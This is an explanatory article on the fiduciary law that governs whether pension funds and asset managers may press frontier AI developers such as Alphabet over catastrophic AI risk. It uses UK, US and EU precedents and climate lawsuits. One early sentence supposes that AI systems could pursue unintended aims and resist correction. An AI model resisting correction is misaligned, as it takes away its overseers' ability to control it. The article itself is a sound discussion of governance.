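# Fiduciary duty and institutional investor stewardship over frontier AI developers

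## Who owns the companies building frontier AI, and what can those owners do?

Institutional investors, such as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, insurers and the asset managers they hire, invest money on behalf of other people or a state. Together they own most of the shares in the big American technology companies. Mutual funds and other institutions hold about 74% of Microsoft's shares, according to *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, an ownership page on the financial site Investing.com. Some of these companies are frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. American public pension funds used their money and votes to press companies over South Africa in the 1980s and, more recently, over fossil fuels. People now disagree about whether investors are allowed or required to do the same over the dangers of advanced AI, and whether it would change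 anything.

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act loyally and prudently when managing money for other people, known as beneficiaries. The duty of loyalty forbids using their money for anyone else's purposes. The duty of prudence requires care, skill and a sound process. Stewardship is the use of an investor's rights and influence to protect the value of its investments. A trustee who presses an AI company to be more careful may be practising good stewardship or may be spending beneficiaries' money on a private cause, and much of the disagreement is about how to tell the difference.

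Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI will cause mass death, loss of human control over AI, or comparable damage to society. People who take it seriously worry that a model could help a small group make a biological weapon or cripple infrastructure. They also worry that AI systems doing more and more work unsupervised could pursue aims their developers never intended, and resist correction. Some of these people run frontier AI companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a stock market listing that year and gave safety work as the reason.

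The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. Investors also disagree about AI. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) sorts them into seven types, including one that most fears catastrophe and loss of control and another that worries most about moving too slowly and missing the benefits.

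### From a pay packet to an Alphabet share

American public pension funds held $6.51 trillion at the end of June 2025, according to *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance*, an article in the Texas Law Review. A clerk in a state office might pay part of her salary into one of these funds each month, and her employer pays in as well. The fund, usually a trust, invests the money and promises her a pension that depends on her salary and length of service. She is a beneficiary of the fund, but she owns no Alphabet shares and has no vote at Alphabet.

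A pension fund member may be able to vote for some of the people who run her fund. Members of CalPERS, the Californian fund with two million members and about $500 billion, elect six of its 13 board members, and members of the Texas state employees' fund elect three of six trustees. Members of New York State's fund have no such say over investment. The State Comptroller, an elected official, has sole discretion over how the fund of almost $268 billion invests and what it asks of companies.

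The pension fund is an asset owner. If it buys Alphabet shares itself, it gets the vote. The largest state funds manage an average of 44% of their assets in-house, and they tend to keep the simple, index-tracking part there. But outside asset managers, which invest for a fee, handle most public pension money. Suppose the clerk's fund hires one and buys units in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list, normally in proportion to market value. The pension fund then owns units in the index fund, but the index fund owns the Alphabet shares and therefore gets the vote.

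In practice, the asset manager's stewardship staff cast the vote. Vanguard, one of the largest managers, has separate teams for different groups of funds. Its *Investment Stewardship Quarterly Engagement Report Q1 2026* (2026) describes the team that votes and talks to companies for the equity index funds advised by Vanguard Capital Management, a Vanguard subsidiary, and certain sister firms. That team follows policies that each fund's board or adviser adopts. Clients can sometimes keep the vote. Alphabet (2026) reported in the proxy statement it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting that BlackRock held 356.9 million Class A shares and had sole voting power over 321.1 million of them. BlackRock could sell the remaining tenth but had no sole right to vote them, presumably because some clients had kept that right.

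Alphabet's share structure further reduces the clerk's influence. The company has 5.8 billion Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 5.5 billion Class C shares, which carry none. Close to half of the clerk's money in Alphabet therefore buys no vote. Insiders hold almost all of a third class, which carries ten votes a share and gives the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin a majority of the votes.

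Fiduciary duties apply along this chain, though scholars disagree about whom a public fund's managers owe them to. On the usual view, managers must maximise the fund's economic value for its members. *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* argues against that view. The clerk's pension is fixed, so investment gains and losses don't affect her, and taxpayers cover any shortfall. The article concludes that managers owe their duty to the fund, as a public body with public goals. That conclusion would not apply to a typical private-sector scheme, where a worker's pension is whatever their own account is worth at retirement.

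### The tools

Engagement means asking a company, privately or publicly, to change something. It is the least visible tool and the most common one. Asset managers differ in what they will use it for. A Vanguard team that covers part of the firm's funds engaged with 118 companies between 12 January and 31 March 2026. In its account of those meetings, Vanguard (2026) wrote, "we do not use engagements to pursue any public policy objectives". A pension fund that wants such a manager to raise catastrophic risk with Alphabet would have to present it as a risk to shareholders' returns, or raise it with Alphabet directly.

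Shareholders also elect directors. At Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and a board committee then reviews the offer. All ten nominees won in June 2026. John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, had the lowest support, at 85%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a seller of company-filings data, estimates that his support was 54% if the ten-vote shares are excluded. The estimate assumes that all of those shares backed the board, which is likely, but Alphabet does not disclose how they were voted. Votes against directors seldom remove anyone, and investors use them mostly to express displeasure publicly. In 2004, CalPERS withheld its votes from directors at hundreds of companies because they let their auditors do other paid work. That year it also led a failed campaign to unseat the chief executive of the grocery chain Safeway.

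A shareholder proposal is a request that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting, and in the United States the result usually does not bind the company. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's shareholders vote on a proposal asking the company to report on how well its human rights checks work and whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document by Investor Advocates for Social Justice in favour of the proposal, reports that a Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders filed it, and that the same request won over 26% of the vote in 2025. The filers own a little over $300 million of Microsoft shares, roughly a hundredth of one percent of the company, so a proposal lets very small shareholders make very large ones take a position. The legal footing of proposals is uncertain. The Securities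 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, is moving to end federal oversight of such votes, and Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026).

Managers with thousands of holdings face far more ballot items than their staff can study, so many pay a proxy adviser, a firm that researches the items and recommends how to vote. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the industry. Their clients can follow, adapt or ignore the advice, but a recommendation reaches many investors at once, so companies and campaigners work hard to win it.

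### Which developers have public shareholders

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have traded on the stock market for years, and anyone with an index fund probably owns some of each. Two more developers joined them in 2026. SpaceX went public in June together with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic followed in November, though some pension funds had asked it to wait. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day, valuing the company at about $2 trillion (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*).

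Many investors owned a small part of Anthropic before its IPO, without choosing to, because they held shares in Amazon or Alphabet. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives prospectus figures of 14.6% for Amazon's stake and 13.4% for Google's. These stakes carry no vote on general matters. The public's shares do, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

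OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026. It filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview with Garfinkle (*Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The most recent account, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), narrows that to the first half of the year. It also reports, without naming a source, that OpenAI cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. If this is right, safety may not be the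 only reason for the delay, and private investors had some bargaining power over OpenAI that autumn. Outsiders cannot question a private company at an annual meeting, but they can influence it through the price and terms they accept when it wants their money.

A few asset managers are the largest outside owners of the listed companies. Vanguard holds 9.67% of Microsoft, BlackRock 7.96% and State Street 4.04%, according to *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*. Microsoft has one vote per share, so each manager's share of the votes matches its stake. At Alphabet, however, BlackRock's 6.1% of the Class A shares carries only 2.5% of the votes, and Vanguard's 8.5% would carry 3.5%.

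Those Alphabet figures come from February 2024 filings, and a single team no longer votes all the shares in the Vanguard figure. Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* explains that in January 2026 the firm divided the management of its US funds between two advisers with independent stewardship teams. One of them, Vanguard Capital Management, reported 7.48% of Alphabet's Class A shares and the same percentage of Microsoft at the end of March 2026. Campaigners now have to persuade two Vanguard teams instead of one, and the teams may disagree.

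### Why an index investor cannot simply sell

Much of the money in this chain is invested in ways that do not let the investor sell shares in a company whose conduct they dislike. Caldecott estimated in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX make up about a fifth of the MSCI World, a widely used index of large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. About $20 of every $100 that the clerk's fund puts into a product tracking the index therefore goes to those seven. The developers' own share is less than a fifth because Broadcom and Nvidia are primarily chip suppliers, though the estimate predates Anthropic's listing.

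An index fund promises its customers the return of the index, less a small fee. Its manager must buy what the index provider adds and may not drop a company over its safety record. Index funds will therefore have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever their managers think of its price or conduct. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules in 2026 to add large new companies to their indices faster, and Anthropic will enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, about a month after its first trade, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The bank Berenberg expected index-tracking funds to buy more than $19 billion of the shares in the first month. Another firm, Intropic, estimated the purchases at 29% of all the shares sold in the offering, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Forecasts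 for the Nasdaq-100 funds alone range from $4.6 billion at Bloomberg Intelligence to more than $12 billion at JPMorgan, so the exact sums are uncertain.

A pension fund that invests through an index fund has more freedom than the index fund does. It can move to an index that leaves certain companies out, or have a manager run a separate portfolio without them. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, sold its shares in listed gun manufacturers in 2013, and three New York City pension funds finished divesting from fossil fuels in 2022. Leaving out the AI companies is a much bigger bet. If they make up a fifth of the index and beat the rest of it by ten percentage points in a year, a fund without them trails the index by two points, or $200 million on a $10 billion portfolio, and it beats the index by the same amount if they lag by ten points. The trustees would have to defend that bet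 under their duty of prudence. They would also give up their votes, and the shares would pass to a buyer who might care less about the risks from AI.

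## Does the law allow a pension fund or asset manager to act on catastrophic AI risk?

Trustees need a lawful reason to write to Alphabet, even though that is a much smaller step than selling its shares. Suppose a pension fund wants Alphabet to let independent experts test its most capable AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and to publish the results. The trustees might worry about Alphabet itself, because a disaster traced to one of its models could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. They might worry about their whole portfolio, because the same disaster could damage hundreds of other companies in it. Or they might think that nobody should release a system that could kill large numbers of people, whatever the effect on returns.

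Under British and American law, whether the trustees may send the letter to Alphabet depends mostly on their reason for sending it, even though the wording could be identical in all three cases. No court in either country appears to have ruled on a fund that pressed a company over catastrophic AI risk, so lawyers have to reason from a case about miners' pensions, another about an airline, and a long debate over climate change.

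### The miners' pensions and the Law Commission's test

The leading English case is *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The National Coal Board and the miners' union each appointed half of the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme. The union's trustees, led by its president Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its overseas investments, ran down those it had, and kept out of energy businesses that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, which for a pension scheme normally means their best financial interests. He also held that trustees must put aside their own political and moral views.

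The union's trustees also argued that a prosperous coal industry would be good for the scheme's members. Megarry thought the connection "too remote and insubstantial", since many of the beneficiaries no longer worked in coal. A fund that wants to protect the wider economy from AI is making a similar argument, and would have to show a closer connection to its members' interests. Its case is stronger than the union trustees' in one respect, because an AI disaster could reduce the value of the fund's own investments.

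In 2014 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, tried to settle what else trustees may consider. *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024), a paper by the legal and financial experts of the Financial Markets Law Committee, explains the result. Trustees should take into account financial factors, which are any factors relevant to balancing returns against risks. Non-financial factors are those that trustees consider for some other purpose, such as showing disapproval of an industry. Trustees may generally act on these only if they have good reason to think members would share the concern, and only if the decision does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

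The UK Supreme Court endorsed this test in 2020, in a case about local government pension funds. Lord Carnwath wrote that the criteria were now generally accepted as lawful. But a committee of the Association of Pension Lawyers disputed the Law Commission's analysis the same year.

Trustees who wrote to Alphabet purely to protect the public would have to pass both parts of the test. They could survey members to learn their views. The financial part is easier to pass with a letter than with a sale of shares. If Alphabet makes up 4% of a £10 billion fund and outside testing lowers its share price by 1%, the fund loses £4 million, or 0.04% of its assets, which is hard to call significant.

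Trustees may not need the test, because FMLC reads "financial" broadly. On its account, whether a factor is financial depends on the trustees' motive for considering it. Trustees should look for financial risks to a single investment, to the portfolio and to whole economies that matter to the fund. Diversification is unlikely to remove a risk that affects the entire system. Trustees may also give weight to a risk that nobody can quantify, and may turn down an investment with an attractive forecast return because of such a risk. This matters for AI because estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously.

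The committee was writing about climate change, but it thought the approach was relevant to other sustainability questions. It took economy-wide climate risks seriously because the physical damage, policy changes and litigation were by then apparent. Trustees have less evidence of that kind about catastrophic AI risk. They could start with the developers' own warnings, but they would need advice on how a disaster might affect the fund's investments, and a record of why they found that advice convincing.

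### Britain's new guidance

In 2025 the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a change in the law that would have let trustees consider system-level risks, members' views and the foreseeable effects of the companies they invest in, the pensions magazine IPE reported. The government offered guidance instead. According to the pensions consultancy LCP, the government's amendment would have required trustees to have regard to that guidance. The House of Lords rejected the amendment by 225 votes to 202 on 23 March 2026, and the guidance lost its statutory basis (Universal Asset Owners, 2026).

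The Department for Work and Pensions published draft guidance on trustees' fiduciary duty in November 2026. As Conway reported in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation*, the draft tells trustees to feel confident about considering systemic risks, even uncertain ones, that could affect investment outcomes. Its examples include "technological developments", climate change and biodiversity loss. It also encourages trustees to consider engagement and working with other investors on risks too large for one scheme to manage.

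The draft also lets trustees consider how their decisions could affect members' future living costs, where there is a credible financial connection. An AI-assisted attack on power or food supplies might reduce what every pension can buy, even if the pension fund's assets were intact. Under the draft, trustees could treat that as a financial concern.

Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether this is new. Slaughter and May said in January that the guidance could go beyond what the firm thought trustees had to take into account (*Pensions Essentials*, 2026). Peter Bedford, a Conservative MP, asked what would happen to pension pots if trustees used the "systemic risk" provision to choose lower-yielding investments. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, replied that the guidance creates no new duties, protections or liabilities (UK Parliament, *Workplace Pensions*, 2026). It will therefore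 not protect trustees whose reasoning is poor. According to Slaughter and May, the government expects to finish the guidance in early 2027.

Britain's Pensions Regulator has separately told trustees to examine their exposure to AI, according to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*. The regulator is concerned that too much money depends on AI doing well, so it wants trustees to look across the whole portfolio and test how it would perform in a severe market downturn. A trustee could cite the guidance as a reason to study AI risk at portfolio level, but it gives little support for a request for safety testing.

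### ERISA and the Labor Department's changing rules

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, covers most private-sector workplace pensions in the United States. Section 404 requires fiduciaries to act "solely in the interest" of a plan's participants and beneficiaries, and for the exclusive purpose of providing them with benefits and paying reasonable expenses. They must also act with the care and skill that a prudent person familiar with such matters would use.

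In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the US Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. A plan therefore cannot justify writing to Alphabet by citing harm to the public. This is an odd result for catastrophic risk, because keeping a participant alive is not a benefit the plan provides. English law is a little more flexible. The Law Commission wrote in 2017 that trustees must sometimes consider non-financial factors when the potential harm to members is serious enough.

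The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has repeatedly changed its position on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Its 2020 rules, under Donald Trump, required fiduciaries to choose investments on financial grounds and added special duties to monitor voting. The proxy-voting specialist Manifest notes that many people thought those duties discouraged funds from voting at all. The Biden administration removed them in 2022. Its rule let fiduciaries consider the economic effects of climate change and use ESG factors as a tiebreaker between equally good investments, according to Weinberg (2026) in *News & Commentary*.

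In March 2026, the second Trump administration made a first proposal, the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026). It would protect fiduciaries who follow a set process when choosing the investments in a 401(k), an individual retirement account that workers hold through their employer. Manifest found nothing in the proposal about proxy voting.

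A second proposal, from late November, does cover voting. According to Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026), it would end the tiebreaker and a provision on participants' preferences, and officials expect it to make ESG funds a rare choice in workplace plans. The department is taking comments until 25 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026). As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, objects to the proposal in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026).

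The November proposal seems narrower than the ban on considering ESG factors that Weinberg describes. According to a fuller summary by AiSeek, in Japanese, fiduciaries could not start from any goal other than the plan's financial ones, or consider factors collateral to participants' financial interests at any stage. The same limits would apply to voting policies and engagement. A lawsuit that might cut Alphabet's share price is not collateral to those interests, so a fund could still cite that risk when asking about safety testing. A fund that cites damage to its whole portfolio would have to show how that damage affects its own participants' accounts.

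### What the court decided in Spence v American Airlines

The court case that should most worry an ERISA fund is one that Bryan Spence, a pilot, brought against American Airlines on behalf of participants in its 401(k) plans. The plans held ordinary index funds run by BlackRock, not ESG funds. Spence objected that BlackRock used the shares in those funds to press companies over climate change, including by supporting dissident directors at ExxonMobil in 2021, and that American allowed it to do so.

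In January 2025 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that American Airlines and its benefits committee had breached their duty of loyalty by letting the airline's corporate interests and BlackRock's ESG interests influence how they managed its retirement plans. BlackRock was a large shareholder in American and held some of its debt, which gave the airline a reason to please BlackRock. O'Connor found no breach of the duty of prudence, because American monitored its managers much as other large plans did.

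O'Connor awarded no damages that September because the participants had not proved that the plans lost money. He instead ordered American to keep its plans' voting and stewardship free of non-financial aims and to add independent members to the committee.

Under the loyalty ruling, a company that runs an ERISA plan could face legal trouble over its asset manager's letter to Alphabet, even if the letter costs the plan nothing. The risk would be greater if the company had a conflict of interest. Microsoft's retirement plan, for example, would be badly placed to ask Alphabet to delay a model, because the two companies compete. But O'Connor objected to pursuing non-financial aims for their own sake, and did not forbid fiduciaries to act on a real financial risk. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it.

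Asset managers have less freedom than many of their clients. Even *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* accepts that mutual fund managers should concentrate on economic value, because their investors bear every gain and loss. One solution is to let clients opt in to stewardship that presses companies harder, as BlackRock and State Street now do on matters such as climate change, which Rissman described in *When Fiduciaries Collide*. Neither firm appears to have announced such an option for catastrophic AI risk. A manager that created one would act on its clients' instructions, which is legally much safer than acting on its own convictions.

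### State laws pull public funds in both directions

State law governs state and city pension funds, which ERISA does not cover. It often copies ERISA's requirement to act for the exclusive benefit of members. Some legislatures have added restrictions. A 2023 Florida law requires public pension boards to consider only financial factors when they invest and vote, and excludes social, political and ideological aims. A Florida fund could still write to Alphabet about the risk of lawsuits, because that is a financial factor.

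The portfolio argument might no longer be available in Florida if the state adopted a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. The model law's definition of "material" risk excludes risks that are mainly "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". Rissman, who wants trustees to act on systemic risk, presents the model law as part of a wider campaign. In July 2025, financial officials from 21 states wrote to large asset managers, criticising them for treating predictions about the distant future as long-term risks. In February 2026, the chair of a US House committee wrote to CalPERS that its climate investing and labour standards were prohibited activities, and hinted that Congress might extend ERISA to state funds.

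Other states encourage or require what Florida forbids. Illinois tells its public funds to consider sustainability when they invest. In 2021, Maine required its pension fund to sell its fossil fuel investments. Public funds in Maryland, Vermont and Connecticut have written systemic risk into their voting guidelines, and Vermont's guidelines include a threat to vote against directors over it. A fund in one of these states could add AI to its guidelines without inventing a new legal theory.

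*The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance* finds that suits against ESG investing and engagement by public funds usually fail, although judges have not abandoned the principle behind them. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a challenge to fossil fuel divestment by three city funds because the workers who sued would receive the same pension either way, so the judge did not have to decide whether the funds had acted properly. The main constraint on public funds is therefore political, since a legislature can change the rules and voters can replace an elected comptroller.

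### The European Union and Norway

EU law is more permissive. According to *Redefining Fiduciary Duty* (Karamally and Franco, 2025), the EU's 2016 directive on workplace pension funds requires them to consider ESG factors in managing risk. Article 19 also requires member states to let funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on those factors. A Dutch or Irish fund could therefore cite Alphabet's effect on society as well as the risk to its own money, within its general duty to invest prudently. A separate directive on shareholder rights requires institutional investors to publish an engagement policy or explain why they have none, but it does not specify what they should ask companies to do.

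Norway's finance ministry requires the country's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, to seek the highest possible return at acceptable risk. The fund's mandate also states that good long-term returns depend on sustainable development and well-functioning markets, so the fund has written authority to consider the whole economy. It already measures economy-wide risks. Rissman notes that one of its estimates put the average expected loss from physical climate damage at 19% of the value of its US shares.

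Norway has separate ethical guidelines for excluding companies from its fund on moral grounds. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the guidelines. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell large American technology companies. The suspension did not cover the fund's voting or its talks with companies, so a request to Alphabet for safety testing would fall under the ordinary mandate.

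### How the request to Alphabet fares

The table shows how the British and American rules apply to the fund's letter, assuming that the trustees took advice and recorded their reasons, and that the reason they gave was the real one.

| Reason for the request | UK trust law | ERISA plan | Typical US public plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to Alphabet | Yes, if the trustees consider it financially material | Yes, including under the November 2026 proposal | Yes, even in states such as Florida |
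| Risk to the whole portfolio | Probably. The 2026 draft guidance supports it, but no court has tested it on AI | Arguable, if the trustees can show a financial benefit to this plan's participants | Arguable in most states, but not where the law excludes systemic risk |
| Harm to the public | Only if members would probably share the concern and there is no risk of significant financial detriment | No | Doubtful under an exclusive-benefit rule, barred in Florida, and possible where state law directs it |

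The risk to Alphabet itself is the legally safest reason for a fund to act, but it supports the narrowest range of requests. Alphabet would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so a fund that relies on this reason can ask only for precautions that are worth their cost to Alphabet's own shareholders. Independent testing might well qualify, but a long delay to a profitable model probably would not. To ask for such a delay, the fund would then need the portfolio argument.

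### Is the financial reason a pretext?

An opponent can accept all of this and still say that the letter breaches the duty of loyalty. The opponent would argue that people rarely come to worry about human extinction by studying Alphabet's cash flow, so the trustees started with the worry and looked for a financial reason afterwards. The Labor Department similarly explains its November proposal by saying that fiduciaries could use the existing provisions to hide personal preferences. The duty of loyalty forbids mixed purposes because nobody can verify a trustee's motives, and on a strict reading, trustees with mixed purposes breach it even if the beneficiaries lose nothing.

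Such an opponent also finds the financial reason weak. If Alphabet delays a model and a competitor releases a similar one, the fund's members lose money on Alphabet and are no safer. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no pensions to pay. Even if the letter works, the members pay for a benefit that goes to everyone, and paying for public safety is the job of governments.

Trustees can make a financial case for acting on catastrophic AI risk without mentioning extinction. If a cyberattack used one of Alphabet's models to shut down payment systems for a month, the fund's investments would lose value while its members still needed their pensions. Trustees routinely ask companies about cybersecurity and audit quality without calculating what each question will earn, and few people consider this disloyal. Trustees may also care personally about a subject, provided that a colleague with no view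 on AI could read the file and reach the same decision on financial grounds. The English courts judge how trustees reach a decision and accept that there may be several proper answers. The Financial Markets Law Committee says that trustees who act for a proper purpose and weigh the relevant matters "should not fear liability".

That answers the charge of pretext better than it answers the doubt about whether the letter would achieve anything. *In the Line of Duty?* (Walkate and Stewart, 2024), written for a project that the World Bank commissioned, draws on a literature review and about 30 interviews about investors and systemic risk, mostly in relation to climate. It concludes that fiduciary duty is neither a blocker nor an enabler. The duty already allows investors to act on a material risk they can do something about, but most have neither the budget nor the influence to change a whole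 economy. By that standard, a fund can more easily justify a cheap, specific request to Alphabet than an expensive campaign to slow down the industry.

Alphabet's directors also have duties, which may conflict with what a fund asks of them. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a case about Meta, a Delaware court held that directors owe their duty to the long-term value of their own company's shares, not to the other investments of diversified shareholders. Alphabet is also a Delaware company. If its board decides that outside testing would cost Alphabet more than it saves, the board can refuse a fund's request for it, even though the fund's trustees were entitled to ask.

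## Can a fund be legally obliged to act?

Trustees who are legally allowed to write to Alphabet about catastrophic AI risk are normally also free not to. A fund member who thinks the trustees are obliged to act would have to persuade a court, and the nearest precedents are a handful of lawsuits about climate change.

Whether a fund can be legally obliged to act depends on what the claimant wants the court to order. A duty to consider AI risk would require the trustees to put it on an agenda, take advice and reach a view. They could meet that duty and still do nothing, if they had good reasons. A duty to manage the risk would require a sensible response, such as questioning the fund's asset managers or limiting its exposure. A duty to vote in a given way would go furthest, for example by making the fund support a shareholder proposal for outside testing of Alphabet's models.

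The duty to consider has the firmest legal basis. Under the Law Commission's test, British trustees should already take financial factors into account, so a board that accepts that AI risk is financially material cannot ignore it. Some lawyers think courts would go at least this far on climate. Pension Policy International's *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk* describes a June 2025 legal opinion that all investment fiduciaries already have a duty to consider sustainability, given what researchers now know about the economic damage from climate change and nature loss. The opinion is not binding, however, and no judge in the cases below has found a pension fund in breach for ignoring climate risk.

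### Rest settles in Australia

Mark McVeigh, a member of the Australian pension fund Rest, sued the fund in 2018. According to the Australian environmental law group EDO (2020), he alleged that by neither disclosing nor managing its climate risks, Rest had failed to act in members' best interests and with proper care, skill and diligence. The case never reached a judgment on those duties. CCLI's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026) recounts that the judge, in a ruling on costs, called the case "moderately complex" and declined to treat it as a dry dispute about the wording of a statute.

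The two sides settled on 2 November 2020. In its *McVeigh Settlement Statement* (2020), Rest accepted that climate change was "a material, direct and current financial risk" and could have catastrophic economic and social consequences. The fund said it would identify the risk, quantify it where possible for each asset and for the whole portfolio, and test its strategy against at least two climate scenarios. It said only that it would "actively consider" climate resolutions, which left it free to vote against all of them. Rest accepted that it should consider and manage the risk, but did not admit in the statement that it had broken the law.

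The settlement does not bind other funds. The law firm MinterEllison's *Judgment or not, superannuation trustees must not ignore climate risk* argues that official guidance had already raised the standard of care and that the settlement reflects this. That is plausible, because judges assess prudence partly by what comparable trustees do. Few funds yet appear to examine catastrophic AI risk, so the same reasoning helps trustees who do nothing about it, as it helped American Airlines on prudence.

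### Two defeats in England

Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two professors, are members of the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), Britain's largest pension fund. They sued the directors of its trustee company personally over pension cuts and over the scheme's fossil fuel investments, which they said exposed it to serious losses. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in July 2023.

The claimants lost largely because they sued on behalf of the trustee company. This meant they had to show that the company had lost money, that its loss mirrored their own, and that the directors had benefited personally. But when a pension fund's shares fall, the trust fund loses money, while the company that runs it may lose nothing. The court found no prima facie case that the company had lost money. It also gave little weight to a survey in which most respondents favoured divestment, because only a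 tiny proportion of active members had answered.

McGaughey (2025) complains in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors’ duties, and derivative claims* that the judges ignored evidence that fossil fuels had earned less than renewable energy. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright emphasises the court's view that this kind of claim is exceptional and is not meant to let members monitor every step directors take. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*, the professors were really challenging the fund's investment policy and should have sued on that basis. The judges left open a different claim, in which members sue on behalf of the trust, but McGaughey reports that such claimants would have to canvass other beneficiaries' views. The case therefore did not settle whether trustees must manage climate risk.

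The other English case was about company directors, but it is a more serious problem for anyone suing over AI. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue 11 of Shell's directors on the company's behalf. It wanted a declaration that they had breached their duties and an order requiring them to adopt a proper strategy for climate risk. It complained, among other things, that Shell had no interim target for cutting the total emissions from customers' use of its products.

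In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (Trower, 2023), the judge accepted for the purposes of the application that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to Shell, and Shell broadly agreed. But ClientEarth also had to show that the directors had no reasonable basis for thinking their response to these risks was in Shell's interests. Its own witness conceded that there was no universally accepted way to judge whether a company's targets and strategy fitted the Paris climate agreement. The judge refused permission in May 2023 and again in July, after a hearing.

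Trustees' duties differ from directors' duties, but English courts also allow trustees a range of proper decisions. A fund that studied AI risk and chose a modest response would have a strong defence. A fund that had never discussed the risk would find it harder to rely on the Shell case, because Shell's directors had a strategy to defend.

### Young Canadians sue CPP Investments

The most important live case is in Ontario, where four young Canadians sued CPP Investments in October 2025. The fund manages about C$732 billion for the 22 million people in the Canada Pension Plan. The plaintiffs will become eligible for their pensions between 2058 and 2069. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Pension Fund Sued by Young People Over Climate Risks* (2025) quotes their allegation that the fund failed to "prudently identify, assess or manage climate-related risks." They want more disclosure, as well as declarations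 about the fund's duties, but are not seeking money.

Part of the claim rests on the duty to treat generations even-handedly. The applicants say the fund favours present returns over the security of people who retire after 2050. This argument may be harder to make about AI because, if a catastrophe is as near as some people fear, a member aged 60 is exposed to it too.

The applicants also criticise the fund's modelling. Ecojustice's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Climate Risk Case* (2025), a briefing from the charity representing them, objects that the fund relied on a commercial model known to miss systemic risks, without explaining how it applied its own judgement to the results. Norway's sovereign wealth fund used the same model and called its estimates of physical damage "implausibly low". CPP Investments' published estimates of its own losses from physical damage have ranged from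 4% to 15% as its methods changed. If the court agrees with this criticism, trustees will have to ask how a consultant produced a number before relying on it.

CPP Investments wants the court to dismiss the case. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, it argued that it owes no fiduciary duty to the applicants or any other contributor, according to *Protect our pensions* (2026) by Shift, a campaign group that supports the applicants. *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty* (Brezden, 2026) reports the argument as a denial of any "direct" duty. In its 2025 response to the lawsuit, the fund said that it must manage the money in contributors' best interests. These positions are compatible if the fund has duties under its statute that individual contributors cannot enforce. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it accepts the fund's argument, contributors might be unable to sue the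 fund over AI.

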